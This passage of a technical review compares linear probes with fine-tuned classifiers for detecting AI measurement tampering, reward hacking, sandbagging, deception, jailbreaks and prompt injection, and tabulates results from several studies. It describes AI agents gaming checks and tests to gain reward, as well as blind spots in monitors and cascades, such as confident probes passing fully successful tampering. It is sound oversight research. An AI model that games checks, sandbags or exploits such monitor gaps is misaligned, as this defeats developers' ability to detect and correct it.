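Whole-model training adds little over probing if the frozen features already contain what the task needs and the labels identify it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this with classifiers that had learned shortcuts. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier can get most images right from the background alone. The researchers kept such a classifier's features and trained a new last layer on a small set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common.

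They measured accuracy on the group of examples where each classifier did worst, such as waterbirds on land. The last column gives results for a method that trains the whole model and uses group labels to give more weight to the groups it handles badly:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Whole model with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
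| Hair colour in photographs | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Relations between sentences | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

With suitable labels, the two approaches come within 3 points of each other on all four datasets. The ordinary classifiers evidently had useful features for the real task but gave too much weight to the shortcut.

Such features often survive even when the shortcut is perfectly reliable in training. Kirichenko and colleagues placed a simple handwritten digit above each picture to be classified. When the digit always matched the label, the classifiers relied on it completely and got every mismatched example in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still classify the lower picture well when that picture showed another digit or an item of clothing. It did much less well with cars and trucks, which are harder to learn.

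Evidence labels resemble this case, because tampering and disagreement between measurements always occur together in the training data. The frozen features may well distinguish them, but Kirichenko and colleagues' method needs examples in which the real feature or the shortcut is present without the other. For tampering, those would be labelled fake positives, which a developer doesn't have. Roger and colleagues liken their probe on trusted data to retraining a final classifier on data free of spurious correlations. But trusted labels leave the same ambiguity, so they don't determine which feature the probe uses.

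Even balanced data may not be enough to prevent reliance on shortcuts. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical data, last-layer re-training can improve accuracy in the worst group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

### Conditions for agreement

The number of labels also matters. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which probing could do better than fine-tuning with very few examples, even in distribution, but fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. More labels help whole-model training most when the inherited features lack information the task needs.

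The theory and the experiments on other tasks lead to the following predictions. The tampering results test few of them, because Roger and colleagues did not set out to vary these conditions one at a time:

| Condition | Prediction | Do the tampering experiments bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited features fit the labels | If a short head fits them well, both procedures give similar detectors. If no head does, retraining changes the features. | Partly. The similar results on the altered stories are consistent with this, but there are no data on how far the features moved. |
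| Number of labels | With few labels, probing is safer. More labels help retraining learn missing features. | No. The diamond data had 8,000 evidence labels per version, with no comparison at other sizes. |
| Learning rate | Small steps and short training keep the detectors similar. Large steps or long training can separate them. | Hardly. Probes and whole models used different rates, with no reported sweep for this comparison. |
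| Starting head | A head from a trained probe usually causes less distortion than a random one. If a feature is missing, a fast-learning head may work better. | No. There are no results for either remedy. |
| Size of the shift | On examples like the training data, retraining does as well or better. After a large shift, probing does better if the inherited features are good. | Yes, weakly. Retraining did worse on the diamond and text properties data, but the size of the drop is unknown. |
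| Linear readability | If a weighted sum can extract tampering, a probe can be enough. Otherwise retraining may have an advantage. | Partly. A truth-trained probe was nearly perfect on the main stories, but there is no whole-model result on evidence labels to compare. |

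## Probes and fine-tuned classifiers in current language models

Roger and colleagues tested their tampering detectors on models from 2023 with at most 7 billion parameters. Several groups have since compared probes with fine-tuned classifiers on larger models, though for other detection tasks. When both detectors used the same model, the one with more trainable weights usually did better, which is the opposite of the result on the diamond and text properties data. But these groups trained their detectors on labelled examples of the behaviour they wanted to detect, whereas evidence labels cover only tampering that partly failed.

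### Training more of the same model

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for names, dates and citations that a language model has made up. For each model, they trained a linear probe near the last layer and a second detector that added *low-rank adapters* (LoRA) to such a probe. Adapters are small trainable matrices added alongside a model's fixed weights. They change the embeddings that the probe receives, with far fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning.

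The training data were about 25,000 responses from five models. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label the entities in the long responses. The two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, reached these AUROCs:

| Test set | In the training mix? | 8B, probe | 8B, adapters | 70B, probe | 70B, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | yes | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Short trivia answers | yes | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
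| Long medical answers | no | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Mathematical reasoning | no | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On medical answers, the adapters kept nearly all of their lead over the probes. On mathematics, where the detectors had to recognise wrong solutions instead of made-up entities, the 70B adapters' lead shrank to 0.011. With a threshold that flagged 10% of correct solutions, the 70B probe caught 69% of the wrong ones and the adapters caught 65%. The 70B results fit the theory that a large shift favours probing, but the 8B model's adapters kept their full lead on the same test.

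Adapters also change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limited this by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities. With a strong penalty, the 8B detector still scored 0.890 on long factual answers, and the model's outputs hardly changed. A similar penalty might let a developer retrain a measurement predictor on evidence labels while keeping its measurement predictions accurate, but Roger and colleagues don't report trying this.

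In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic varied the number of layers they retrained to detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons. Many of these prompts were *jailbreaks*, which disguise a request to get it past a model's safeguards. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts included disguises absent from training and 2,500 successful attacks by human testers.

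They started with the largest model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family and compared detectors built on it with smaller models from the same family, all fully fine-tuned. Their score was a version of AUROC that counts only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%:

| Detector on the largest model | Performance | Illustrative extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average embedding | below a classifier costing 0.6% of the largest model | 0.1% |
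| Probe on a running average of scores | between classifiers costing 2% and 9% | 0.1% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | between classifiers costing 2% and 9% | 3% |
| Last layer retrained | about equal to a classifier costing 25% | 4.25% |

Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one, and all these versions performed slightly worse than the fully retrained model. Most of the gain over a linear probe therefore came from retraining a single layer. The best learning rate depended strongly on the number of layers trained, so the researchers had to lower it as they trained more. This makes it more likely that a badly chosen learning rate hurt whole-model training in the 2023 comparison.

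The partly retrained models had a much higher loss on familiar data than smaller, fully retrained models that did equally well on the test prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think that starting from a larger model helped the partly retrained models generalise in a way that the training loss did not reflect. This is another reason not to use loss on held-out evidence labels to choose between a probe and a retrained model for detecting tampering.

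### A large model's probe against a smaller classifier

A company that already runs a large model can add a probe to it at almost no extra cost. The practical alternative is often a separate, smaller classifier, so some studies compare detectors built on models of different sizes.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained on about 8,000 synthetic texts written by GPT-4o and tested on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations involving tools. Their main probe used activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and learned how much weight to give each position in the text. They also fully fine-tuned four smaller models on the same synthetic data.

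The 70B probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916. It beat the fine-tuned 1B models and a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, but not a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.887, so full fine-tuning beat probing by at least about 0.03 when both used the 8B model. The researchers estimated that the 70B probe needed about a million times less computation than the medium-sized classifiers if the 70B model had already processed the conversation.

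The weak result for Gemma-3-12B may not be typical of fine-tuning. The model's AUROC on one development set was below 0.7 when McKenzie and colleagues combined gradients from 128 small batches for each update, but around 0.9 when they combined 4. They suspect that even the final version was poorly tuned. Without these details, a reader could not tell whether the model did worse than a probe because of a bad setting or a real limit of fine-tuning. The same uncertainty applies to the 2023 result on whole-model training.

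At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. Single words caused some of the probe's mistakes. For example, it flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without "emergency".

A better training method can bring a probe much closer to a fine-tuned classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They averaged its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) and weighted the training loss towards the positions with the highest harm scores. This weighting reduces the penalty for giving a harmless opening a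 low score when the harm comes later.

The comparison classifiers were a fully fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model about a third of its size. The probe and both classifiers had thresholds that flagged 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of successful attacks in about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose attacks had not appeared in training. It beat the smaller classifier and almost matched Haiku, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe missed more attacks without the averaging and the modified loss, or with fewer layers.

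Averaging the outputs of the probe and Haiku worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of the two fine-tuned classifiers. This gives some support to Roger and colleagues' suggestion to combine several tampering detectors. But detectors trained on evidence labels could all learn to predict visible disagreement, and would then miss the same fake positives.

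### Which procedures these studies compare

None of these models had learned to predict measurements first. In the two-by-two table of starting points and trainable weights, the studies therefore belong in the row for the pretrained model, although most of their models also had general training as assistants. They include probes on such frozen models, the combination that the 2023 paper left out:

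| Study | Only a probe changes | More weights change | Main difference from tampering detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama 8B and 70B | adapters on the same models, between the table's two columns | Training includes made-up entities of the kind the detector must find. |
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | largest Claude 3 Sonnet model | some or all layers of the same model, and all layers of smaller ones | Disguises change, but training labels still mark harmful requests. |
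| McKenzie and colleagues | mainly Llama 70B | all weights of four smaller models | The text usually shows how high the stakes are. Successful tampering makes failure look like success. |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | all weights of two smaller models | The detectors train on complete harmful exchanges, not only on failed attempts. |

Fine-tuning could therefore outperform probing in a study because it makes fuller use of good labels, but that result would be little evidence of how either method behaves when the labels also fit a wrong rule. The studies also cannot show whether training a model to predict measurements first makes it a better or worse detector.

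### Detecting reward hacking

Research on reward hacking is closer in subject to measurement tampering. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) used Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of AI agents working at a command line. Some agents solved their task, while others got the reward by exploiting a flaw in the check. The researchers trained a 14-million-parameter transformer from random weights to give similar embeddings to records with similar labels. The labels indicated whether the agent received a reward, whether it exploited the check and whether someone had told it to. The researchers then froze the network and trained a linear probe to detect exploits.

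On 690 records from unseen tasks, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.947, close to the 0.951 of a language-model judge. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the probe caught 83% of exploits and the judge caught 71%. But the probe's AUROC fell to 0.621 when the researchers removed the agents' written reasoning and left only their actions and the computer's output. A new network trained on records without the reasoning reached 0.763. Language-model judges scored 0.917 in a similar test on the full dataset, so the actions contain much more information than the small network learned to use.

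The detector may partly rely on recognising rewritten text as a shortcut. The dataset's makers had a language model rewrite the agents' messages in the exploit records to remove open references to hacking, but they describe no such rewriting for the other records. Evidence labels raise a similar difficulty, because the two training classes differ in more than the presence of tampering.

Training on the exploit label had already shaped the whole network, so this probe differs from one trained on a frozen measurement predictor. The procedure amounts to training a whole model from random weights, which the two-by-two table does not include. Belenky and colleagues also had labelled examples of successful exploits, and they did not test a probe on a frozen large language model.

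Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied the internal state of a large model. Their agent, Qwen3.5-27B, worked on programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose designers had corrupted the tests so that only a cheating program could pass. Such tasks would give a developer examples known for certain to be fully successful tampering, which evidence labels do not provide. A detector trained on these examples would still have to generalise to ordinary tasks, where honest success is possible.

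Meek and colleagues compared average embeddings from passages where the agent hacked, passages where it explicitly declined to, and the rest of its reasoning. The directions for hacking and declining partly overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 (0 means unrelated and 1 identical). Both kinds of passage tend to come near the end of the agent's reasoning, when it settles on what to do. A probe trained to separate hacking from all other reasoning could therefore partly detect that a decision is near. To remove the shared part, they subtracted one direction from the other. They mainly wanted to reduce hacking and did not compare their monitor with a fine-tuned classifier.

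Even a near-perfect probe may be of little use if the hack is obvious. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the hack was copying a value from the prompt, which a simple text search could find as well as the probe could.

### Why detectors fail on new data

A probe can fail on new data even when the model's embeddings contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing conversations to distinguish deceptive from honest answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested it on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly.

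They described the embeddings by their *principal components*, the directions along which the training data vary most. They then trained new probes on the same role-playing data, but let them use only some of these directions:

| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, full embedding | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
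| Trained on role-playing, directions chosen using labelled examples of the new kind | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new kind of deception | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On average, 8 to 15 directions were enough for the third row. The directions that mattered most to the original probe did not transfer, and seemed to encode surface features of the role-playing data. For the second row, a language model read the training examples at the two extremes of each direction, described how they differed and judged whether that difference would generalise. This used no data from the new tasks.

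A developer without labelled fake positives cannot use the third method but might be able to use the second. A language model could look for directions that separate interference from honest work and reject those that only separate consistent from inconsistent measurements. Nobody in these studies tried this on tampering data, and the poor result on sandbagging suggests that it may recover only a small part of the achievable performance.

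More training data can make a probe less reliant on some shortcuts. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to recognise when an AI agent has just read a malicious instruction hidden in an email, web page or other outside source. In an earlier study of 80 agent records, researchers had warned that such probes can learn peculiarities of the dataset instead. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in one experiment with Qwen3-8B, where a probe trained on a small dataset soon did well on the training data but worse on new environments, attacks and agent instructions. The gap narrowed as the training set grew, and with 256 examples the probe reached an AUROC of 0.909 on the new cases.

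With the full training data, probes on eight models, the largest being Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 0.934 to 0.979 on those cases. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers picked each model's layer by its result on the same test. Probes on two models that had only been pretrained did almost as well, at 0.964 and 0.945, so a frozen pretrained model is a good enough starting point for this task.

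More evidence labels would not solve the corresponding problem for tampering. Adding examples can expose an accidental cue if it fails on some of them, but disagreement between measurements matches the evidence label on every example. A probe that relies on this disagreement would do equally well on training and held-out evidence labels, so the narrowing gap that reassured Dong and colleagues would give no reassurance here.

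Longer inputs alone can also make probes less reliable. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for cyberattacks generalised badly to long ones. Averaging over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage, while a probe that learns which positions to emphasise can raise too many false alarms. Using the highest score at any position, or the highest average over a short stretch, worked better. This is relevant to tampering by AI agents, whose records can be far longer than the benchmark's programs and stories. The researchers compared their probes with prompted Gemini models, so their results do not show whether a fine-tuned classifier would handle long inputs better.

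Such shifts can also affect fine-tuned classifiers. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares several trained classifiers for unsafe prompts with an 8-billion-parameter model that only received instructions. On familiar data, a fully fine-tuned classifier was ahead by 7.8 percentage points. On two of three new test sets, the prompted model beat all the trained ones. The trained classifiers also ranked safe and unsafe prompts less accurately there, which a different threshold could not have fixed. However, the prompted model was about twenty times larger and might have seen the test prompts in pretraining.

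The same study found that the random seed, which affects the order of the training data, among other things, mattered far more on new data than on familiar data. Accuracy on familiar data varied by about 1.5 points between runs, but the share of harmless prompts that classifiers wrongly flagged on new data varied by as much as 13 to 18 points. A single whole-model run on evidence labels could therefore give a misleadingly good or bad result even if its loss looked normal.

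Probes can keep working after the model they were trained on undergoes substantial further training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe prompts on four pretrained models and applied them unchanged to later versions trained to follow instructions or to imitate a reasoning model. The direction that best separated safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by at most about 0.05, and sometimes rose. It is unclear whether probes would also keep working if the further training rewarded a model for predicting misleading measurements, because such training may strengthen a rival feature as well as rotate the useful one.

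### Costs in deployment

Companies often combine the two kinds of detector in a *cascade*, in which a probe checks everything and passes selected cases to a more expensive classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems for detecting harmful exchanges:

| System | Compute relative to the first system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
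|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a fine-tuned classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic ran the last system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, and the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, down from 23.7% for Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The gain in security is less clear than the saving in compute, because testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts and would have found fewer than two at the previous system's rate.

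In Google's cascade, Kramár and colleagues used the probe's answer when its score was very high or very low and sent uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using Flash for about 8% of prompts gave a slightly lower error rate than using Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. In a separate comparison, a cascade did better than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

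A tampering detector could save money in the same way, but both designs let cases through when the probe is confident that they are harmless. If a probe trained on evidence labels has learned to detect disagreement, it will be most confident that cases of fully successful tampering are harmless, and those cases will never reach the second classifier. A developer could also send that classifier a random sample of the apparently clean cases, but this would help only if it had learned to detect something other than visible disagreement.

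A probe adds almost no computation only if the monitored model has already computed the embeddings. A measurement predictor that is separate from the AI agent must first process the agent's actions to produce them. Unless the developer also needs the predictor's predictions, probing the frozen predictor therefore takes about as much computation as running a fully retrained detector of the same size.
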